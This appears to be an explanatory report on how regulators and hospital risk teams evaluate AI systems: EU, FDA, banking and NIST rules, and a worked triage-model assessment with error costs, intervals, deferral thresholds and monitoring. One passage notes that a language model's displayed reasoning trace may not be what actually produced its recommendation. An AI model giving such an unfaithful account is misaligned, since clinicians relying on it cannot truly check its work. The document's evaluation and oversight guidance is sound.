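The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, is 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, and until then developers of those products need to satisfy only the older EU device rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that these dates are fixed and don't depend on whether the technical standards are ready. A system that goes on sale before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless its developer later changes the design significantly, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that public authorities use.

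It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. The article is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in that chapter. So it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

The delay was partly due to slow work on technical standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as giving companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. Both matter because the Act doesn't define words such as "appropriate". A developer who follows an official harmonised standard also gets a legal presumption that the system complies.

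Europe's AI standards are behind schedule, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management in organizations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, so developers do not yet have a harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or robustness.

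### Medical devices and planned changes to models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell an AI system as a medical device. The company must state the device's intended use, including which patients it is for, and supply evidence for that use. For many devices, this has meant showing equivalence to an existing product rather than running a trial.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that developers keep test data separate from training data, show that the test data represent the intended patients, report results for subgroups and explain how they will handle changes in performance after release. The guidance does not make any of this a legal requirement. More guidance may follow, since AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, as Taylor (2026)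 reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA noted that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are not designed to predict how the devices will behave when conditions change (Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

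The FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan for models that change after release. For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might want it to work with a new camera.

1. The maker describes the planned change, which is to retrain the model on photographs from the new camera.
2. It writes a protocol that says how it will collect the photographs, which ones it will keep aside for testing, and what share of cases the new version must catch on both the old cameras and the new one.
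3. It assesses the risks, such as worse results on the old cameras, and explains how the protocol would reveal them.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker doesn't have to apply again to release a version that passes the protocol's test. This is practical for models that change every few months, but it covers only changes the maker foresaw. The test also has to measure the right thing. A protocol that left out the new camera could miss the kind of differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between versions of their eye model.

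Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) dates the first of these plans to as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them and the FDA issued guidance.

### Decision support that a clinician can check

Some clinical software is exempt from FDA review, for a reason directly related to reasoning quality. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out these criteria.

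- It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The last criterion lets software offer reasoning that a clinician can review instead of evidence that a regulator has checked. This is sensible for a calculator that shows a dose formula and the child's weight, because a pharmacist can redo the sum. It is much riskier for a language model. The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do, and doesn't expressly require that the displayed basis actually produced the recommendation. An unfaithful trace could therefore still seem to give the clinician something to review.

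The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued the document on 29 January (Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026)). According to the National Law Review, the agency will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions therefore remains more likely to count as a device. This fits the evidence on human review reasonably well, since a doctor with a deteriorating patient has little time to check anything, though more time doesn't guarantee a good review.

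The 2022 version of the guidance recommended that developers describe their data so that clinicians could judge whether it represented their own patients. Cooley describes the 2026 changes as incremental. Under this approach, a busy clinician with a product description may be the one who checks whether the test conditions match those in which the tool is used.

### A discussion paper on generative AI

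The FDA is still deciding how to handle devices that use generative AI, such as language models. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA (2026)). The agency says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

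*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a scheme that grades each function of a device by how much the system does and how badly an incorrect output could hurt someone. The first scale runs from offering information, through directing a clinician's actions and acting under supervision, to working alone. A system that summarizes notes would need less evidence than one that adjusts a dose without supervision.

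Evaluation before sale would then resemble the licensing of doctors. The developer would put the device through benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safe behaviour and generalizability, and would follow these with some form of clinical confirmation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour:

- evaluation on past patients' data
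- shadow deployment, in which the system runs on live cases without affecting care
- conversations with people trained to play patients
- judgement by clinicians
- prospective studies

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment looks especially valuable for detecting distribution shift, because the cases come from where the system will be used. Benchmarks of analytic ability, or clinicians' judgements, could also check the reasoning behind right answers, though nothing yet requires developers to do this.

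The FDA would evaluate the finished product that people use rather than the general-purpose model inside it (RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This is the right thing to test because a prompt or a search tool can change how the same model behaves. But the product's maker may know little about how another company trained the model. The FDA therefore also asks about master files, which would let the model's developer give the agency information directly.

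Lenz objects that the paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though companies are supposed to derive their pass marks from those requirements. The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmarks, clinicians' review of samples and checks for declining performance. Lenz also objects that the FDA has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to act on them.

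Comments closed on 19 October. More than 500 people and organizations had responded, with competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). Covington thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away.

### What bank supervisors expect of models

Banks have judged models on more than accuracy for longer than most industries have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to examine whether a model's design made sense, test its behaviour over a range of inputs and show that it was robust and stable.

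On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps three parts of the old approach to validation.

Reviewers assess a model's **conceptual soundness**, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. This is the closest the guidance comes to a check on reasoning, because a reviewer could object that a model relies on a feature with no sensible connection to the outcome. According to the guidance, examining the theory may be impractical for some models, and reviewers can instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Comparison is a weak substitute if the other models learned the same shortcut.

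In **outcomes analysis**, the bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model.

**Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Under the guidance, testing during development may include out-of-sample cases, which the model hasn't seen, and out-of-time cases, which come from a different period, but it requires neither. Out-of-time cases are useful for detecting problems caused by distribution shift. For a model built on 2022 loans, testing on loans from 2024 shows whether it still works after two years of change, which a random sample of other 2022 loans can't show. The guidance also has no equivalent of the old sentence about showing that a model is robust and stable.

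The new text is also less strict and narrower in scope, applying mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

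The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance, saying they are new and changing quickly, and promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether an applicant will repay, but not a language model that reads her documents or drafts her refusal letter.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed part of this gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". According to the OCC (2026), how closely a bank controls a system could depend on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can initiate payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

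Under the OCC's framework, banks may consider whether a decision is reversible, whether they can explain it and whether their data are representative, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Their monitoring may cover not only average performance but also rare events that could do serious harm. This improves on an accuracy score, which such events can barely affect. However, these steps are optional. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports.

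State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use. A lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

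The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a points-based score. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points in each category with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose she gets 20 points for income, 12 for length of employment and 30 for her payment record, while the averages are 35, 15 and 32. Her largest shortfall is 15 points, on income, so income is the main reason.

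This works well when each factor has its own points. In a complex model, the effect of income may depend on the age of the account, debts and dozens of other inputs, so income has no fixed number of points. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, and two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

The law in effect requires lenders to give their actual reasons, but those reasons don't have to be sound. The letter that cited the applicant's income when the real reason was her postcode would break the rule. But a lender who truthfully names an irrelevant factor has given a valid notice, unless the law forbids using that factor, as with race or sex. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice can list "length of residence" without stating whether it was too short.

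### NIST's work on measurement

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods for American industry and government, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. To address distribution shift, the framework recommends that organizations demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment and document how far the results generalize beyond the conditions in which they developed the system.

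More recent work concerns language models. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and in February a report called *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The report separates two quantities that a single score can blur. If pⱼ is the chance that a model answers question j correctly, then for a benchmark of m questions

benchmark accuracy = (1/m) × Σ pⱼ

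generalized accuracy = the average of p over all the questions of that kind that someone could have asked

Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly. Repeating the test shows no variation, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a larger population, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. Narrowing that range requires new questions, because rerunning the same ones gives the same result.

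Reporting the wider range would make many comparisons between models less misleading. It would not solve the tumour-slide problem, because generalized accuracy still measures performance only on questions of the same kind as those in the test.

### Prescriptions in Utah and auditors for six companies

Utah is trying an approach in which physicians review an AI system's decisions less closely as experience with it grows. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, a system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that checks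 a weekly sample.

If the system prescribed wrongly for one patient in 100, the chance of no wrong prescriptions would be 37% among the first 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 1% among the first 500. The stages can therefore detect common errors but will probably miss rare ones. Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes with creams and gels do limited harm and a doctor can correct them. The reviewed patients are also actual users of the service, so the test conditions initially match deployment. The weekly sample will have to detect any later change in who uses the service.

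Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should measure. It is too early to know whether they will look at how models reach their answers.

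### Right answers that nobody has to explain

Duties to give reasons mostly apply after a bad outcome. American lenders must explain refusals, and Article 86 lets people who think a decision has harmed them ask for an explanation. Nobody has to explain an approved loan or a correct diagnosis. This makes sense as protection for individuals, but it means that complaints don't reveal faulty reasoning that gives right answers until conditions change and the same fault produces a wrong one.

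Reviewers who check a model's conceptual soundness under the banking guidance could catch such a fault, because they examine the whole model without waiting for a complaint. But the guidance is unenforceable, and it excludes language models, whose written reasoning is the easiest to sample and grade. The FDA's exemption for decision support also concerns the basis of every recommendation, right or wrong, but it leaves clinicians to check that basis.

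Regulators have some reason not to make every developer report how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning yet. Nobody has shown directly that these faults predict later errors, and the available graders are unreliable, so the reported rates would depend heavily on who did the grading. Requiring developers of consequential systems to have experts examine a sample of right answers would be more defensible, since it would at least reveal obvious faults, such as a fixed dose for every child.

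### Who has to show that the test fits the deployment

Suppose a hospital buys an X-ray system that performed well at four other hospitals with different scanners and patients. American device law requires the maker to support the system's intended use with evidence, and that use may cover all adults with suspected pneumonia. The FDA's device rules don't require the hospital to show that its own patients resemble those in the test.

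The AI Act will divide responsibility between the developer and the organization using the system. The developer must use data suited to the intended setting, and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The organization must monitor the system in use and, if it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If this hospital is in the EU, these duties will apply from August 2028. Even then, a developer that defines the setting as "European hospitals" could test the system under conditions very different from those at any one hospital.

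American banking guidance puts the responsibility most clearly on the user. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, development data and performance, and should check that it remains accurate and suitable for the bank's purpose. The guidance acknowledges that the seller may withhold code, data or methods, but doesn't require disclosure. The bank can still compare the model's predictions with its own customers' repayments without the seller's cooperation, though it may take years to find out whether a new loan is repaid.

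## What evidence should a risk team ask for before relying on a score?

When no rule requires a supplier to show that its test matches a particular hospital, the hospital's risk team has to check. As an illustration, suppose a hospital receives 10,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. A supplier offers a language model that reads each letter and marks it urgent (an appointment within two weeks) or routine (a wait of about four months). The supplier reports 95% accuracy on 200 letters from other hospitals.

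One letter in ten is urgent, so a program that marked every letter routine would be 90% accurate while missing all 1,000 urgent patients. The team can't judge the 95% score without knowing which errors make up the other 5%. Real referral tools have the same problem. The urgent-care journal JUCM describes a study in which a model for triaging referrals to specialists was 71.6% accurate. It found only 54.2% of the referrals it should have picked out, though it correctly passed over 80.1% of the rest.

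### The decision and the cost of each kind of error

The team first writes down what happens after a letter is marked urgent or routine. A patient whose letter is wrongly marked urgent takes an early appointment from someone else. If a letter is wrongly marked routine, an ill patient waits for months, and nobody rereads the letter during that time. The hospital's doctors decide that one missed urgent patient is as bad as 20 unnecessary urgent appointments.

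The figure of 20 is a value judgement, so no test can supply it. It also depends on how many appointments the hospital has. For this reason, *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark of triage in Nigerian primary care, scores models under three sets of penalties. Where hospitals have room, a missed emergency carries a penalty of 50 units and needless referrals carry a small one. Where hospitals are nearly full, immediately referring someone the clinic could have treated carries a penalty of 8 units.

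The ratio determines how sure the model should be before it marks a letter routine. If p is the probability that the patient is urgent, a routine mark has an expected cost of 20p and an urgent mark has an expected cost of 1 − p. Urgent is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 / (1 + 20) = 4.8%

A model that isn't told how much worse one kind of error is than another still behaves as if it had a ratio between them. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues measured these hidden ratios in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), using the scenarios from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked each model separately for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation, then worked out which ratio best explained both answers. The ratios differed widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

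When the researchers stated a ratio in the prompt, most models' decisions shifted in the right direction. Claude models' decisions shifted less than instructed, and those of some small models running without reasoning hardly shifted at all. The hospital should therefore state the ratio and then check whether the model's decisions follow it. The study is weaker evidence of how well models recognize emergencies, because its 64 clear emergencies are variations on two scenarios.

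### The expected cases and the changes to plan for

Next the team describes the letters it expects, including who writes them, which specialties they concern and what they tend to leave out. It also lists the changes staff can foresee and decides how to test for each.

| Foreseeable change | Effect on the cases | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring clinic closes | More patients with several illnesses | Score these patients separately |
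| Family doctors start writing letters with AI | Similar patients, different wording | Rewrite a sample of old letters with AI and compare the marks |
| A new guideline makes a symptom urgent | The same letter has a new right answer | Change the instructions and check that the marks follow |
| A screening campaign begins | Urgent letters become more common | Recalculate misses and false alarms with 20% urgent |

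The people who do the sorting now should help write this list. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Stanford's hospital uses to find surgical patients who also need a general hospital doctor. Doctors rejected many of its suggestions for reasons that had little to do with medicine. In 30 of 203 apparent false alarms, the patient was going to a unit that the service doesn't cover, often intensive care, and in 22 the patient belonged to the wrong surgical service. The tool lacked these exclusions, although staff could probably have named them in advance.

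### How many cases the test needs

The supplier's model was right on 190 of 200 letters. The usual 95% interval around that score is

0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 92.0% to 98.0%

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula makes small tests look more precise than they are. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate. Here the Wilson interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%, which means between about 270 and 900 errors in 10,000 letters. That range applies only to letters like the supplier's.

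A random sample of 200 of the hospital's own letters would fix the second problem but would contain only about 20 urgent ones. If the model caught 19 of them, the interval for its catch rate would run from 76% to 99%. The hospital could expect to miss between 9 and 236 urgent patients a year.

The team therefore draws 300 urgent and 300 routine letters from the past year. The supplier's model, which we can call model A, catches 210 of the urgent letters (70%) and correctly marks 294 of the routine ones (98%). It is right on 84% of this sample, but urgent letters make up half the sample and only a tenth of the hospital's post. Weighted to match, its accuracy is

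0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 98% = 95.2%

The supplier's figure was correct, and the model still misses three urgent patients in ten.

If the team chooses the 300 urgent letters using the marks that staff gave at the time, it will leave out every urgent patient whom staff missed. At Stanford, doctors' everyday decisions agreed with a later consensus review in only 75% of cases, and the doctors had flagged just 55% of the eligible patients. The hospital should have doctors reread a sample of all letters and look up what happened to the patients.

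The Stanford figures also show how a change in the reference answers can be mistaken for a change in performance. The tool was 96% accurate against consensus labels on 232 past cases and 79% accurate in use, where Wang and colleagues compared it with the treating doctors' decisions. Some of the difference may come from the doctors' own errors. The researchers had also developed the tool on those 232 cases, which could have inflated the first score. A hospital can avoid that inflation by keeping its test letters away from whoever writes the model's instructions.

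**Failures that should never happen.** The team may want to be sure that the model never marks a letter as routine when the letter describes signs of pressure on the spinal cord. If the model's true failure rate were p, the chance of no such mistakes in n letters would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n letters without a mistake, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With no failures in 300 letters, the upper bound is about 1%. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6%.

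A random sample may include too few cases from a rare group to show how reliable the score is for that group. If 3% of the hospital's referrals concern pregnant patients, a random sample of 300 letters will include about nine. Even if all nine answers are right, the error rate could be as high as 28%. To lower that bound to 1%, the team would need right answers on 300 letters about pregnant patients, as many as the hospital receives in a year. It can select these letters from earlier years, or accept a bound of 5%, which requires right answers on 60 letters.

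Testing before use becomes impractical for rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many failure-free tests a decision requires. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test. By the paper's calculation, the tester then needs at least 915 failure-free cases if an unsafe system fails once in 100 cases, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. A hospital worried about failures as rare as one in 10,000 has to limit what the system may do on its own.

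### From error rates to expected harm

The team also tests a rival model, B, on the same 600 letters. It catches 285 of the urgent ones (95%) and correctly marks 270 of the routine ones (90%), so its weighted accuracy is 90.5%. The table shows both models' results scaled to a year, alongside those of the nurses who sort letters now.

| | Model A | Model B | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
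| Urgent patients missed | 300 | 50 | 120 |
| Unnecessary urgent appointments | 180 | 900 | 600 |
| Cost (20 per miss, 1 per false alarm) | 6,180 | 1,900 | 3,000 |

Model B is the least accurate, but its errors do the least harm overall. If one missed patient in 20 suffers lasting harm from the delay, model A's misses would harm 15 people a year, the nurses' six, and model B's two or three. Exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm hardly matters here, because model B does less harm than model A whenever a miss is more than 2.9 times as bad (720 extra false alarms divided by 250 fewer misses).

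Published results contain the same kind of reversal. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models judge the urgency of patients' messages and cases. On 527 clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right level 85.3% of the time, was too low in 7.1% and too high in 7.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79.3% of the time, too low in 2.5% and too high in 18.2%. If all errors in the same direction are equally harmful, Gemini is the better choice whenever an underestimate is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an overestimate. About half of these cases were emergencies, so a clinic with few emergencies would have to redo this calculation with its own mix of cases.

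When the models replied in ordinary conversation instead of picking a level, Gemini's underestimation rate rose to 16.5% and Claude's to 25.6%. The hospital should therefore test the finished product with the instructions and output format that staff will use.

The team should make two more checks before rejecting model A. First, it should compare both models with the 20-to-1 ratio stated in their instructions. Model A may only need a different instruction, since Yamin and colleagues found that models which rank patients well can still set the referral threshold in the wrong place. Second, the team should count appointments. Model B would mark 1,850 letters urgent, so if the hospital has only 1,500 early appointments, 350 of those patients will have to wait. If nobody sorts the letters further, about 180 of the 350 will be truly urgent cases, and model B will lose most of its advantage.

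The harm estimate assumes that errors rise in proportion to volume. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same approximation, multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, and notes that this treats failures as independent. Because a shift in conditions can cause many failures at once, the estimate describes an ordinary year rather than the worst one.

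### Altered, repeated and disputed letters

Suppose the hospital has enough appointments and continues with model B. The team takes 100 letters and makes two altered copies of each. In one copy, they change something irrelevant, such as the order of the paragraphs or the patient's name. In the other, they change a fact that should reverse the mark, and a doctor confirms that it should. The team also runs the original letters a second time, because some marks will change by chance.

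| Version | Correct response | Wrong responses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | Same mark | 4 |
| Irrelevant change | Same mark | 6 |
| Decisive change | Opposite mark | 18 |

The irrelevant changes had little effect beyond that of a rerun. The 18 failures are more serious, and the interval for the failure rate runs from 12% to 27%. What the failures have in common is more useful than how many there are. If 11 of them involve drugs that suppress the immune system, which make a fever much more dangerous, the hospital can add a rule that sends every letter naming such a drug to a nurse. Some of the altered letters should have words missing, since Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found that missing words did more damage than typing errors.

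To measure consistency, the team runs each of the 300 urgent letters five times, as Linzmayer and colleagues did with their cases. Model B catches 276 letters every time, 15 letters three times in five, and nine letters never. Its average catch rate is still 95%. If the hospital ran every letter three times and treated it as urgent if any run flagged it, it would catch about 14 of the 15 unstable letters but raise more false alarms. It would still miss the nine letters that Model B never catches. The extra runs don't narrow the interval, because it still depends on the same 300 letters.

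The test should also include letters on which doctors disagree. In *AcuityBench*, five emergency physicians independently judged each of 667 cases and disagreed substantially on 217. Another physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's middle answer on only six, so a single expert's answer key for such cases would be close to arbitrary.

The hospital asks five doctors to mark 60 difficult letters. Their 300 votes split evenly between urgent and routine, but the model marks 45 of the 60 letters routine. Accepting either answer would hide this tendency, as in the ChatGPT Health study, so the team should also record how often the model chooses each answer. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a letter that two of the five doctors consider urgent should usually get the early appointment. A model that always matched the majority would therefore deny early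 appointments to some patients who should get them.

### Checking the reasoning behind right answers

The team draws 100 letters at random and keeps the model's reasoning trace for each, including those with right answers. Two doctors mark each letter themselves before reading the trace. They don't see the reference answer, because reviewers who have it tend to judge the reasoning by the result. They record any faults in the reasoning and whether each could matter for another patient.

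Suppose reviewers find serious faults in three of the 100 traces. The confidence interval for the fault rate runs from 1% to 8.5%, so the team can't distinguish this model from one with six faults in 100. The audit is mainly useful for finding specific faults to test, since there is little direct evidence that faults in a trace predict later errors. If the model treats a normal blood test from six months ago as reassuring in one trace, the team can write 20 letters in which an old result is misleading. If the model marks 12 of them wrongly, the team has found a serious weakness by examining a correct answer. If it marks all 20 correctly, the fault was probably a slip or loose wording.

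### When the system should leave a letter to a nurse

A nurse can read some of the letters instead of leaving every decision to the model. Suppose a nurse's reading counts as 0.2 units, a fifth as much as an unnecessary urgent appointment, and assume for now that nurses make no mistakes. Marking a letter routine without a reading is worthwhile only if 20p is less than 0.2, so p must be below 1%. Marking it urgent without a reading is worthwhile only if 1 − p is less than 0.2, so p must be above 80%. A nurse should read the letters with p between 1% and 80%.

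| Model's estimate | Letters a year | Truly urgent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 6,000 | 18 | Marked routine |
| 1% to 80% | 3,400 | 442 | A nurse reads it |
| Above 80% | 600 | 540 | Marked urgent |

The model now decides 6,600 letters, a coverage of 66%, and is right on 98.8% of them. The yearly cost falls from 1,900 to 1,100: 360 for the 18 missed patients, 60 for false alarms and 680 for the nurses' time. If the nurses miss 22 of the urgent patients they read about and give 100 unnecessary appointments, the cost rises to 1,640, still below the original 1,900. But a supplier could advertise the 98.8% without mentioning the 3,400 letters that the model didn't decide, so a buyer should always ask for accuracy and coverage together.

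A risk team needs evidence that a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 cases given a 1% estimate turn out to be positive. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, even though they ranked patients well. A hospital can work around this by setting its cut-offs from its own reviewed letters instead of taking the model's percentages literally. Reported confidence is also more useful in some models than in others. In *ELICITED* (2026), a test of interactive triage, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency, but some other models were not.

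Cut-offs set this way can stop working after a shift. If urgent letters rose from 10% to 20% of the total and nothing else changed, a letter with an estimated 1% chance of being urgent would now have about a 2.2% chance, and a nurse should read it. A change in the kind of patient can cause more harm. Suppose the neighbouring clinic closes, and the share of urgent letters among those the model marks routine without a nurse reading them rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The hospital would miss 90 patients a year in this group instead of 18. Coverage would still be 66%, so a manager who watched only the workload would not notice the change.

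The opposite failure is easier to notice. If a new letter template lowered the model's confidence on most letters, coverage might fall to 40%, and the nurses would have to read 6,000 letters instead of 3,400. The hospital needs a plan for that too, because overloaded nurses will make more mistakes.

### Monitoring, retests and withdrawal

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for surveillance after release. They argue for testing separately whether the inputs have changed and whether performance has fallen, since either can happen without the other.

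| Measure | How often | Trigger for a retest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter length, sender, specialty and share of letters in each band | Weekly | Any band's share moves by 5 points | New right answers for familiar letters |
| How often nurses override an urgent mark | Monthly | The rate doubles or halves | Errors that the nurses also make |
| Serious reasoning faults in 100 random traces | Monthly | 7 or more, when 3 is normal | Faults that the trace doesn't show |
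| Urgent patients among 300 letters marked routine unread | Quarterly | 4 or more | Trouble confined to a small group |
| Emergency admissions and late diagnoses among patients marked routine | As they occur | Any serious harm linked to a mark | Recent errors, because outcomes take months |

The triggers are a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the true rate is three serious faults per 100 traces, chance alone will produce seven or more in about 3% of months, or roughly once in three years. If the rate doubled to six, the check would detect the change in only about 39% of months, but probably within three months. The quarterly check is stronger. It would raise a false alarm about once in 75 quarters at the normal rate of 0.3%, and would detect a rise to 1.5% in about two quarters out of three.

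Override rates need interpretation, because a rise may mean that the model has got worse or that a new nurse is stricter, and a fall may mean that staff have stopped checking. At Stanford, doctors recorded a judgement for only 17% of the cases the tool sorted. When the researchers reviewed all 19 patients the tool had apparently missed, they attributed two of the misses to the model. At least eight weren't real misses, mostly because a doctor had misread the patient's status or clicked the wrong button.

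True outcomes are the best measure, but they take the longest to obtain. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, notes that outcomes often arrive late or never, and that stable overall accuracy can hide poor results for some ethnic groups. The hospital should therefore break down the quarterly and outcome checks by group, combining several quarters of data where a group is small.

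The hospital should retest the model with every update, even one the supplier considers minor. It runs the old and new versions on the same 600 letters and counts the letters on which they differ. Suppose the new version corrects 15 old errors and makes 35 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 times, so the hospital should keep the old one. Testing each version on a different sample of letters could easily have hidden the difference. The team should add recent letters each time, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling the incoming post. The contract must require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available while the hospital tests.

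The team should also decide in advance when to stop relying on the model. It might immediately stop letting letters marked routine go unread if a patient comes to serious harm, and withdraw the system if the quarterly check fails twice in a row. Withdrawal is realistic only if some nurses stay in practice at sorting letters without the model, which would take about 830 hours a year for 10,000 letters at five minutes each.

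### Which steps have good evidence, and what they cost

Some of these steps have much better support than others. The hours in the table are illustrative and assume five minutes to mark a letter and ten to write an alteration or review a trace.

| Step | Basis | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Test on local, recent cases | Strong: outside tests have repeatedly found losses that the original score didn't predict | 100 (600 letters, two doctors) |
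| Sample sizes and intervals | Strong: mathematics, provided the sample is random | Almost none |
| Count misses and false alarms separately | Strong, but the 20-to-1 ratio is a judgement | A few meetings |
| Altered letters | Good at finding weaknesses, poor at estimating how often they will matter | 33 |
| Repeated runs | Good: they measure consistency directly | Computing time only |
| Several experts on disputed letters | Good evidence that experts disagree; the size of the panel is a judgement | 25 |
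| Audit of reasoning | Mostly judgement | 33 |
| Monitoring triggers | Arithmetic gives the false-alarm rates; the choice of triggers is a judgement | About 75 a quarter |

The initial assessment takes about 190 hours of work, mostly by doctors. That is equivalent to one person working full time for five weeks, which is reasonable for a system that sorts 10,000 patients a year. If the hospital can do only part of the assessment, it should keep the local test and the separate counts of errors, and reduce the reasoning audit first.

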